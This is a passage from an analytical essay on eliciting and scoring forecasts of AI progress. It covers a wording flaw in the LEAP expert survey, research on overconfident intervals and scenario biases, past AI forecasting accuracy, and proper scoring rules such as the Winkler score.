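David Mathers, an experienced forecaster who had answered the survey, shared the report's confusion. He had told Bouchard to take the survey's results seriously, but then realized that he had misread the question as asking for the chance that a scenario would win the most votes. He withdrew most of his claim, though he still thought the survey suggested that Bouchard's view was far from that of most experts.

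### Three questions with different answers

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025), titotal separates three questions that a respondent might have been answering:

- **Belief.** What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- **Winner.** What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
- **Vote share.** What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

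LEAP asked for the vote share. The original white paper described the winner question in a footnote and reported the answers in the main text as if they were beliefs.

Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance. They also think the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake if progress is not. Their answer to the winner question should then be 0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20, or 36%. Even if they think the panel has only a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, their answer should be 28%.

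For the vote-share question, suppose instead that 90% of panelists will say "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% will say it otherwise. The respondent expects a result of either 90% or 20% but has to give a single number, and the best number depends on how the answer is scored.

| Answer | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,127 | **16.1** |
| 23% | 1,039 | 17.7 |
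| 36% | **868** | 24.7 |

The best answer is the mean, 36%, under squared error and the median, 20%, under absolute error. The median is 20% because there is a 77% chance that the vote share will be 20%. Neither answer matches the respondent's actual belief, 23%. (The post uses a panel of 57 people, but its head counts are inconsistent. It gives 13 as the expected number of votes for "rapid" if progress is not rapid, but 11 as the best answer under absolute error.) According to titotal, LEAP scores this question by squared error.

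This also answers a puzzle that Bouchard raised. Suppose someone gives a 51% chance to an AI takeoff so obvious that every panelist would choose "rapid", and a 49% chance to no meaningful progress at all. Should they answer 51% or 100%? The best answer is 51% under squared error and 100% under absolute error. So the Institute's original reading can be right, provided that respondents know how they will be scored and expect a unanimous and correct panel. Without those conditions, the vote share and the belief differ.

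We can also work out a respondent's belief in rapid progress from their answer. If they answer 23% and expect the 90% and 20% shares above, their belief is (23 − 20) / (90 − 20), or about 4%. If they expect only 60% of the panel to recognize rapid progress and 5% to see it where it hasn't happened, their belief is (23 − 5) / (60 − 5), or about 33%. The published average is compatible with both. These calculations assume that respondents worked out the best answer under squared error, which titotal thinks few people would do in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it taken up by the three scenarios, and it didn't end with a reminder of what respondents were being asked.

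### The Institute's defence

The Institute's researchers told titotal that they wanted a question they could score. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and direct answers then couldn't be scored, whereas a panel's vote gives a definite result. This is a strong reason to ask about the panel, but it doesn't justify reporting the answers as beliefs about AI. The same wave also asked for the probability that AI would reach each level of a scale of technological impact by 2040. The Institute said it would never resolve that question, because it was "inherently subjective", and offered prizes for the best explanations instead of scoring the answers. The Institute could have asked directly about the three scenarios in the same way.

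The researchers also argued that a panel is more trustworthy than any one expert. Ezra Karger gave the example of Bob, an expert who will say that the world is closest to "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say separates his own view from the group's, and the Institute can reward him for being accurate. But titotal replied that one number can't show both what a person expects to happen and how they expect the panel to judge it. A person who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance and trusts the panel completely gives the same answer as a person who thinks the panel will choose at random. Karger's example also supports the winner question at least as well as the vote-share question that LEAP asked.

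Karger added that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the error did not affect them much. The critics did not dispute this. Their complaint concerned one of 18 questions, but that question was one of the few about AI progress in general, and readers were likely to quote its result on its own.

### How slow is "slow"?

Bouchard first objected that the slow scenario, the survey's lowest option, described something close to AGI. Bouchard later put that scenario's probability well below 0.1%. The survey had no option for less progress than that, and offering such an ambitious future as the minimum might lead respondents to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

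Bouchard's main evidence was about robots. In the slow scenario, household robots load dishwashers by the end of 2030, but forecasters on Metaculus did not expect a reliable, general household robot until mid-2032. A Morgan Stanley analyst put general-purpose humanoids for household chores about a decade away. Both forecasts concern more capable robots than the scenario's, which are slow and sometimes need help. The scenario's software claim now looks far less ambitious than Bouchard suggested. It requires success on only about half of eight-hour jobs. METR's figure for the longest task that AI can complete with 80% success rose from 1.5 hours to just over 3 hours during the three weeks of the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey.

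Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant to the Institute that year, replied that "best matching" already covers worlds with less progress, since they would still be closest to "slow". He also pointed out that respondents had given "slow" only 28%, so most of them evidently didn't think its level of progress would be hard to reach. His first point is right about scoring, but it means that the 28% combines the probability of a complete stall with that of the world the scenario describes, and readers can't separate the two.

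His second point is weaker. Bouchard answered that a high percentage for the slow scenario could equally be taken as proof that the wording had done no harm, so the results of a single version can't show whether it did. Testing that would require two versions of the question, one with a much lower minimum. Tereick conceded that the question could have included an option for progress that falls short of all three scenarios. Murphy said that a fuller set of scenarios would have tired respondents and worsened their answers, and that other LEAP questions covered a wider range of outcomes.

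### Asking separately about the world and the panel

To replace the LEAP question, titotal proposed three:

- **A.** What chance do you give to slow, moderate and rapid progress?
- **B.** What is the chance that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice?
- **C.** If progress is rapid by your own estimation, what percentage of the panel will agree with you? (The same question follows for the other scenarios.)

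Question A elicits the belief that readers want to know, and the vote in 2030 can settle B. The post treats C as scorable too, but the Institute would first have to ask each respondent in 2030 which scenario they think occurred, and could then score only their prediction for that scenario. C would be useful even unscored, because together with A it gives the vote share that a respondent should expect. A large gap between that share and their answer to B might show that they had misunderstood something.

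Karger and colleagues had already switched from the vote-share question to the winner question before the dispute, in their survey of economists that began in October 2025. The economists' 14% for rapid is therefore a probability rather than a vote share, but it is the probability that a panel will judge progress to have been rapid. An economist who answers 14% and thinks the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong, whether or not progress is rapid, believes that rapid progress itself has only a 5% chance. The same caution applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI forecasts, which also depend on what most of the panel will agree.

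## How people judge ranges and scenario probabilities

Even when a question about AI in 2030 is clearly worded, people usually make their ranges too narrow, which leaves too little probability for outcomes outside them. When they judge a list of scenarios, they tend to give too much probability to those the list describes explicitly.

### Intervals that are too narrow

Soll and Klayman (2004), in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, asked people to estimate numbers such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Each person gave a low and a high figure and was supposed to be, for example, 80% sure that the answer lay between them. The answers fell inside these intervals much less often than the stated confidence implied.

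Some of the shortfall came from people setting widths inconsistently, because an interval that is too narrow loses more coverage than an equally overwide one gains. If uncertainty follows a bell curve, halving the width of a correct 80% interval cuts its coverage to 48%, while making it 50% wider raises coverage only to 95%, for an average of 71%. But the main cause was that the intervals were too narrow for what people knew. Some were only 40% as wide as they should have been, which on the same bell curve would cut an 80% interval's coverage to 39%.

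People's 90% intervals typically contain the true value only about half the time, and expertise doesn't fix this. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates: What Does Expertise Buy You?*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008) asked IT professionals and University of California, San Diego students about both the IT industry and the university, so each group knew one subject better than the other. The experts' intervals were centered closer to the truth but were also narrower. These effects roughly canceled out, so the experts' intervals contained the true value about as often as the non-experts' did. An AI researcher's 90% range may therefore be more informative than an outsider's without being any more likely to contain the outcome.

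Whether people's ranges are too narrow or too wide also depends on the confidence level. Budescu and Du (2007), in *Coherence and Consistency of Investors' Probability Judgments*, found that 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right and 50% intervals were too wide. Schlag and van der Weele (2015), in *A method to elicit beliefs as most likely intervals*, point out that this experiment paid people according to how often their intervals contained the answer, which rewards huge ranges. That incentive may explain why the 50% intervals were too wide, but it makes the narrowness of the 90% intervals more striking. A better payment rule would also penalize width, as proper interval scores do.

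### Other ways to ask for a range

The simplest change is to ask for the endpoints separately. The interviewer asks for a number that has a 90% chance of being below the truth, and then for one that has a 90% chance of being above it. Logically, this is the same as asking for an 80% interval. Yet in one of Soll and Klayman's experiments, coverage was 39% when people gave a range and 57% when they gave two separate endpoints. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author cite these figures in an essay arguing that the evidence for human overconfidence is weaker than it looks. The 18-percentage-point difference partly supports their argument, because it shows that some of the error comes from how the question is asked, but 57% is still well short of 80%.

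In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) let experts choose their own confidence level. Their four-step question asks an expert for a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit, a best guess, and then how confident they are that the interval contains the truth. An analyst can later rescale the intervals to a common confidence level. Across three studies, a total of 79 experts predicted rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. Their 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time on average. Two of the studies compared the four-step question with a three-step version that fixes the confidence level in advance. The four-step question had an estimated advantage of 0.61 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the fourth step may help a lot or hardly at all.

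In a third format, people give probabilities rather than an interval. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) showed people the whole range of possible answers, divided into bins, and asked for the probability of each bin. They called the method SPIES, for Subjective Probability Interval Estimates. A computer then builds the interval, starting with the most probable bin and adding neighboring bins until their combined probability reaches the chosen level.

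Suppose a forecaster estimates the length of the longest software task that AI will be able to complete at the end of next year. They put 10% on less than 4 hours, 30% on 4 to 8 hours, 35% on 8 to 16, 20% on 16 to 32 and 5% on more than 32. For an 80% interval, the computer starts with the third bin (35%) and adds the second, for a total of 65%. It then adds three quarters of the fourth bin to get the remaining 15 points, which gives an interval from 4 to 28 hours.

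| Task | Stated coverage | Achieved with an ordinary range | Achieved with the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge questions (Soll and Klayman) | 80% | 39% | 57%, separate endpoints |
| Disease rates and animal populations (Speirs-Bridge and colleagues) | 80% | not reported | 68%, four steps |
| Temperature in Pittsburgh (Haran and colleagues) | 90% | 74% | 88%, SPIES |
| Temperature in Washington, DC (Haran and colleagues) | 90% | 29% | 74%, SPIES |
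| Years when US presidents were first elected (Haran and colleagues) | 90% | 54% | 77%, SPIES |

The two temperature results are weaker evidence than they look because they measure coverage across people answering nearly the same question, rather than across many questions. Everyone in each experiment forecast the temperature in one city about a month ahead, and the outcomes fell within a band of 6 to 9 degrees Fahrenheit. The test on presidents is better because it had 16 different answers spread over a century. In that test, SPIES intervals were 36 years wide, compared with 18 for ordinary intervals, and their coverage was still below 90%.

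People can also produce a range without estimating any numbers. In *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, a computer offers a person a series of choices and works out from the answers which values remain possible. Across four experiments, these ranges showed much less overconfidence than those from eight methods that asked for values directly.

Another option is to combine several people's ranges. Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating Multiple Probability Intervals to Improve Calibration*, found that several simple ways to do this reduce overconfidence. Suppose three forecasters give 2028–2035, 2031–2045 and 2040–2060 for the arrival of some AI capability. Averaging the endpoints gives roughly 2033–2047. "Enveloping" takes the earliest start and the latest end, which gives 2028–2060. Averaging leaves the typical width unchanged, so any improvement has to come from where the interval sits. Enveloping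 widens the interval, and adding more forecasters can widen it further but never narrow it.

### Are the wider ranges what people believe?

A person who sees ten bins may assign some probability to most of them just because they are there. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that this explained the SPIES results. They asked people to predict the scores of football games or the preferences of other respondents. Only some participants then spread probability over bins before everyone answered the same questions about how confident they were in their original prediction. In one study, participants could also bet on that prediction.

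Hu and Simmons expected that filling in the bins would lower people's confidence. Across ten preregistered studies, it usually raised confidence and sometimes made no difference. Spreading probability across the bins seemed to reinforce what people already believed. Hu and Simmons also failed to reproduce a finding by Haran and colleagues that people give wider ordinary intervals after practicing with SPIES.

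These findings don't cancel the gain in coverage. Someone who needs a range that contains the outcome may not care whether the forecaster feels less certain. But if ranges are wider because people fill more bins, their width depends on how the bins were drawn. Haran and colleagues' data suggest it does. People given 20 bins assigned some probability to an average of 6.4 of them, and people given 10 bins to 4.2. Because the 20 bins were each half as wide, the first group's intervals were narrower. A survey that asks about AGI by decade would probably get wider ranges than one that asks by five-year period.

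In one of Hu and Simmons's studies, the width of people's ordinary 90% intervals had almost no correlation (−0.05) with their willingness to bet on their prediction. The correlation was only slightly stronger for widths from the bins (−0.11).

### How forecasters have done on AI

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) covers the first 38 questions to resolve. Four of these were about AI benchmarks and a mathematics contest.

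| Result that occurred | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

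Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Over all the resolved questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many of the questions suited these rules because the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat trend extrapolation.

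Forecasters who followed AI closely did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) reports a survey of 421 people, most with some professional or academic experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The starting values below include results from OpenAI's o3 model, which the organizers added a few weeks after the survey opened.

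| Measure | Start | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
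| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The largest underestimate was for revenue, which turned out to be about 1.9 times the forecast. Roughly half of that error, in proportional terms, came from the outdated starting figure the survey supplied. It used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times the supplied figure. The rest came from the forecasters' growth estimate. They expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4, and it grew by a factor of about 4.8, which is 1.4 times as much.

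Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who had argued in early 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, the forecast was 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Todd counts three other forecasts as inside their intervals, although some are for dates that have not arrived yet.

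AI has progressed faster in mathematics than almost everyone expected. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

Todd blames two errors. One was to put the forecasts halfway between the older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, when progress in fact stayed on the faster trend. The other was to think about benchmark scores in percentage points. At low scores, Todd argues, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 10% in a year and adds another eight points will predict 18%. Someone who multiplies by five again will predict 50%. (The multiplication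 has to stop working near 100%.)

### Too narrow or in the wrong place?

If forecasters' only error were making their ranges too narrow, outcomes should fall outside them about equally often on each side. But on AI capabilities, most of the large misses were in one direction. All four results in the tournament were better than forecasters expected, and both of Todd's misses underestimated the pace of progress. Widening the ranges would have been a poor remedy, because a symmetric range around Todd's 32% would have had to start at −30% to include a score of 94%.

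The forecasts therefore erred mainly in direction, but they were also too narrow. The superforecasters gave three of the four results in the tournament a probability below 10%. Even with the wrong central estimates, they should have given more probability to results far from those estimates. We can't learn much about width from the AI 2025 survey, because its published results are medians.

Benchmark scores rise together when models improve, so a dozen misses in one direction may amount to one mistake about the overall pace. The direction of the errors also varied by subject. Forecasters in the 2025 survey overestimated public concern and progress on SWE-bench. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that its own scenario also overestimated SWE-bench progress. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. The median superforecaster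 expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Raising that forecast on the theory that technology moves faster than people think would have made it worse.

### Why a detailed story can seem more likely

Adding a detail to a scenario can't raise its probability, but it can make the scenario easier to imagine. This can lead people to judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, an error that Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called the *conjunction fallacy* in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known example, people read about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared deeply about social justice. About 85% of one group thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

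Some critics reply that people take "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. That doesn't explain the result of another Tversky and Kahneman experiment, which is also closer to scenario planning. At a forecasting conference in 1982, they asked one group of participants, most of them professional analysts, for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group judged the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The typical estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Neither group saw the other version, so the first group had no reason to read its question as "suspension without an invasion".

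The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension. AI scenarios often supply reasons too, which is much of their value. But a reader who finds "AI agents automate most office work, and unemployment passes 10%" convincing should check that they give it no higher a probability than they give to unemployment passing 10% for any reason.

The wording of the question also matters. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one, 65% of respondents gave the second group the higher figure. When the question asked for the number of men out of 100, only 25% did. Asking for a count seems to help people see that the first group contains the second.

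### How splitting a scenario can raise its total

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some *support*, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Tversky and Koehler use the term *unpacking* for describing an event by listing its parts. Each part brings its own evidence to mind, so people usually find more support for the parts together than for the whole event. In one experiment, students judged that 58% of deaths in the United States have natural causes. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, at 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

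A forecaster might share the economists' average view that slow progress has a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. We can treat these numbers as the support for each description, then split rapid progress into three cases by main cause: AI takes over AI research, human researchers find a much better training method, or computing power grows far faster than expected. If these descriptions have support of 7, 6 and 6, the total for rapid progress rises from 14 to 19. Rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 100%, the chance of rapid progress is 19 / (39 + 47 + 19), or 18%, even though the forecaster has learned nothing new about AI.

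The number of cases listed can itself affect the probabilities people assign. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argue that people start by giving every listed case an equal probability and then adjust too little towards what they believe. They found this bias towards equal probabilities in five studies. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too.

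Suppose our forecaster's answer gives one quarter of the weight to equal shares and three quarters to their own beliefs. These weights are invented to show how the bias works.

| Cases on the list | Slow, total | Moderate | Rapid, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecaster's beliefs | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Slow, moderate, rapid | 37.6% | 43.6% | 18.8% |
| Rapid split into three | 34.3% | 40.3% | **25.5%** |
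| Slow split into three | 44.3% | 40.3% | **15.5%** |

If the list has three cases, each has an equal share of 33.3%, so the forecast for rapid progress is ¼ × 33.3 + ¾ × 14, or 18.8%. If rapid progress is split into three cases, making five in total, its equal share is 60% and its forecast rises to 25.5%. If slow progress is split instead, the equal share for rapid progress is 20% and its forecast falls to 15.5%. The list's author can therefore move the forecast for rapid progress by ten percentage points by choosing which scenario to split.

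If the economists' reported 14% already included this much pull towards one third, their underlying belief would be (14 − 8.3) / 0.75, or about 7.6%. The reported figure may therefore be too high, but nobody has measured the pull in that survey, so we can't treat 7.6% as a corrected estimate.

A higher total can be more accurate. People who consider "rapid progress" as a whole may forget some of the ways it could happen, and a list would remind them. Forecasters have often underestimated AI, so splitting the rapid scenario might well have improved some past forecasts. But splitting would also raise the total for a scenario that forecasters already overestimate, and it would have made the forecasts for carbon capture worse.

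### What scenario exercises do to judgment

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who collected political forecasts for two decades, tested whether scenarios make experts more accurate. In the exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), specialists and non-specialists worked through possible futures for various countries, such as Quebec's secession from Canada. As the scenarios multiplied, people raised the probabilities of many of them without lowering the others enough, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. Flexible, eclectic thinkers were normally better forecasters than those who relied on one big idea, but the exercises affected them more because they could see how each scenario might come true. Many of the scenarios described dramatic changes that never happened, so the exercises tended to make forecasts less accurate.

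Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, found a more favorable result for ranges. *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) reports experiments in which business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. This is probably an improvement, since people's ranges are usually too narrow. Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias against another, because the vividness that makes a detailed story too believable can also make people take a neglected outcome seriously.

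Schoemaker's result is compatible with Tetlock's because a scenario's effect depends on what its readers already believed, which planners rarely ask about. A vivid story about rapid AI progress may help someone who is almost certain that progress will be moderate, but it may lead someone who already gives rapid progress a fair chance to overestimate its probability.

Other experiments measured decisions instead of forecasts. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning*, found that scenario planning improved the quality of participants' decisions and reduced the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. This is good evidence for using scenarios in planning, but resisting the framing effect is a different skill from judging how likely a scenario is.

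Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, worked with transport professionals instead of students. Using scenarios did not make the experts less confident in general. Those who worked through several scenarios moved towards more flexible investments. The experts also judged an investment more favorably if it would be useful in the scenario they had just considered, and less favorably if it wouldn't. An official who has read only an AI takeoff scenario may therefore overvalue policies that make sense only in a takeoff.

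### Steps for collecting ranges and probabilities

No experiment has tested the following procedure as a whole. Some parts have more support than others, and the advice on splitting scenarios rests mainly on studies of other subjects.

1. Before asking about a trend, show an up-to-date starting value and the result of extending the recent trend. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament didn't beat trend extrapolation, and an old starting value accounts for about half of the revenue error in the 2025 survey. For quantities that grow by multiplication, show the trend on a scale where each step is a doubling.
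2. Ask for the low endpoint, the high endpoint and the best guess as separate questions, then ask how confident the person is in the interval. If readers need a full distribution, use bins, but give half the panel a different set of bins. If the two halves give very different ranges, publish both.
3. Combine the ranges of several people and keep the individual answers, so that readers can see whether a wide range reflects doubt or disagreement.
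4. For scenarios, ask for the probability of each broad outcome before anyone reads a detailed story about it. Ask again afterwards. A large rise may mean that the story reminded people of something they had missed, so ask them what it was.
5. Split a broad scenario only after recording its total. Make the parts add up to that total, or have the forecaster explain why the total should change. Split the other scenarios to a similar depth, or show different lists to different respondents and compare the totals.
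6. When questions resolve, record which side of the range each outcome fell on. If most misses are on one side, the forecaster should move the next range before widening it.

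## Scoring interval forecasts

A forecaster's 80% intervals can contain the outcome exactly 80% of the time and still give readers no information. For example, a forecaster could answer ten questions about benchmark scores, which run from 0 to 100, with "0 to 100" on eight and "exactly 0" on the other two. The first eight intervals are certain to contain the score and the other two almost certainly won't, which gives 80% coverage.

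Some tests check more than the hit rate. Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test, for example, checks that 10% of outcomes fall below the 80% intervals and 10% above, and that misses don't come in runs. *Evaluating Quantile-Bounded and Expectile-Bounded Interval Forecasts* (Taylor, 2021) shows how to pass that test too. The forecaster randomly gives an interval below every possible value 10% of the time, one above every possible value 10% of the time, and one that covers every possible value the rest of the time. Taylor's own test also checks whether misses can be predicted from the forecast itself. Here they can, since anyone who reads "101 to 102" knows that the score will fall below it. Taylor concedes that forecasters might pass the new test with other tricks.

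Paying people to predict their own hit rate doesn't help either. Schlag and van der Weele note that experimenters have tried it and that it is easy to game. Someone can earn the payment by giving ten absurd intervals and predicting zero hits.

The obvious repair, a fixed penalty for each unit of width, can lead a less certain forecaster to give a narrower interval. Suppose the score is 1 for a hit, minus 0.1 for each percentage point of width. If a forecaster's beliefs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the interval with the best expected score has 76% coverage. If the standard deviation is 5, the best interval has zero width, because including even the most likely percentage point would add only 0.08 to the expected score from hits and incur a penalty of 0.1. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) discuss this problem as the Casella paradox in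 *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*.

### The Winkler score

A better score takes account of how far the interval missed. Robert Winkler proposed one in 1972:

Winkler score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearer endpoint, if it falls outside)

Here l and u are the lower and upper endpoints, and α is the probability that the interval leaves out. An 80% interval has α = 0.2, so each point by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds 10 to the score. Lower scores are better.

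Suppose two forecasters give 80% intervals for a benchmark score, and the result is 81. The interval from 80 to 92 contains the result, so its score is its width, 12. The interval from 85 to 91 is half as wide but misses by 4, so it scores 6 + 10 × 4 = 46. The narrower interval would have had the lower, better score if the result had landed between 84.4 and 91.6, which includes misses of less than 0.6.

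Raising the lower endpoint by one point reduces the width penalty by one point for certain, but adds about ten points to the total penalty if the outcome falls below the endpoint. The forecaster should therefore raise it until the chance of a lower outcome reaches 10%. By the same reasoning, the upper endpoint belongs where the chance of a higher outcome is 10%. Forecasters thus get the best expected score by honestly reporting their equal-tailed interval.

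The formula comes from adding two scores for *quantiles*. The quantile at level τ is the value that the outcome has probability τ of falling below, and its score charges different rates for the two directions of error:

- τ × (y − q) if the outcome y is above the reported quantile q
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if it is below

For an 80% interval, the quantile levels are 0.1 and 0.9. If the outcome y is inside the interval, the penalty is 0.1 × (y − l) for the lower endpoint l and 0.1 × (u − y) for the upper endpoint u, for a total of 0.1 × (u − l). If y is below the interval, the penalties are 0.9 × (l − y) and 0.1 × (u − y), for a total of 0.1 × (u − l) + (l − y). Outcomes above the interval work the same way. Multiplying the totals by 10 gives the Winkler score.

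The penalty of 46 is large, but on average the score penalizes a wrong interval width fairly lightly. In the table, the forecaster's beliefs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the interval is centered correctly but has the wrong width.

| Width relative to the honest interval | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty for misses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 39% | 5.1 | 19.4 | 24.5 |
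| 50% | 48% | 6.4 | 15.8 | 22.2 |
| 100% | 80% | 12.8 | 4.7 | **17.5** |
| 200% | 99% | 25.6 | 0.2 | 25.8 |

Halving the width worsens the expected score less than doubling it. The worst intervals in Soll and Klayman's experiments, at 40% of the proper width, would raise the expected score by about 40%. The forecaster who answers "0 to 100" 80% of the time and "exactly 0" the other 20% does far worse. If every result were 81, the average score would be 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 810, or 242.

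The endpoints don't show how far outside the interval the outcome might fall. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to AI completing software tasks longer than 16 hours, the honest upper endpoint is 16 whether those longer tasks would average 20 hours or 200. Taylor suggests using *expectiles* as endpoints instead. These generalize the mean as quantiles generalize the median, so they move when the extreme outcomes become more extreme. Expectiles also have a proper score, but few people know what they are, so a survey would have to explain them.

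### How much choice the scorer has

Winkler's score is one of many that elicit the equal-tailed interval. Brehmer and Gneiting start from a large family of them. Before computing each quantile score, the scorer can apply any strictly increasing function g to both the endpoint and the outcome, and can also weight the two endpoints differently. Under all of these scores, the forecaster's best policy is still to report honestly.

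They then add two requirements. *Translation invariance* means that adding the same amount to the outcome and both endpoints leaves the score unchanged. *Symmetry* means that the score treats misses above and below the interval alike. With these added, the only scores left are the Winkler score and versions of it that are rescaled or have an added amount that doesn't depend on the report.

The proof starts with the case where the outcome y equals the upper endpoint, so only the lower endpoint l adds a penalty. This penalty is proportional to g(y) − g(l), and translation invariance requires it to stay the same when y and l increase by the same amount. So g must rise by equal amounts over equal distances, which makes it a straight line. The same argument works for the upper endpoint, and symmetry then makes the two weights equal. The same result follows if the scorer replaces translation invariance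 with the requirements that the score be smooth and scale with the units.

Translation invariance suits benchmark scores and calendar years better than it suits quantities that grow by multiplication. If an 80% interval for the longest task AI can complete is 4 to 16 hours and the outcome is 32, the Winkler score in hours is 12 + 10 × 16 = 172. For an interval of 1 to 4 hours and an outcome of 8, it is 3 + 10 × 4 = 43. Yet both intervals span two doublings and miss by one, so each scores 2 + 10 × 1 = 12 when measured in doublings. This logarithmic version belongs to the larger family, so forecasters still do best in expectation by reporting honestly. It also stops the questions with the largest numbers from dominating the average.

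Counts cause a different difficulty. Suppose a list has three open problems, and a forecaster gives probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10% that AI will solve none, one, two or all of them. Four different ranges are then equal-tailed 80% intervals under the formal definition.

| Interval | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 80% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
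| 1 to 3 | 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 to 3 | 100% | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Brehmer and Gneiting use this distribution as an example and point out that no proper score for equal-tailed intervals can give a forecaster a reason to prefer one valid interval to another. If the instructions asked for the tightest one, the score would give a forecaster no incentive to follow them. Even a perfect forecaster's 80% intervals may contain the outcome more than 80% of the time, so high coverage on questions about small counts doesn't prove that a forecaster is too cautious.

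### Why no score elicits the shortest interval

"Give me a range you're 80% sure of" allows any range with 80% probability, not just the equal-tailed interval, and Brehmer and Gneiting show that no score can elicit such a range. Suppose two people both give exactly 80% to AGI arriving between 2030 and 2040. The first gives 90% to the range 2032–2045 and the second gives it 70%, so it is a wrong answer for both, and a suitable score must give it a higher expected penalty than 2030–2040. Now suppose a third person's beliefs are the average of theirs. This person's expected penalties are also the average of theirs, so 2032–2045 still has the higher one. But the third person gives both ranges exactly 80%, so both are correct answers and should have the same expected penalty, which no score can provide while also penalizing the first two people's wrong answers.

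A natural way to narrow the request is to ask for the *shortest* interval with 80% coverage. Askanazi and colleagues asked in 2018 whether any score could elicit it, and Brehmer and Gneiting answered that in general none can. We can adapt one of their examples to dates:

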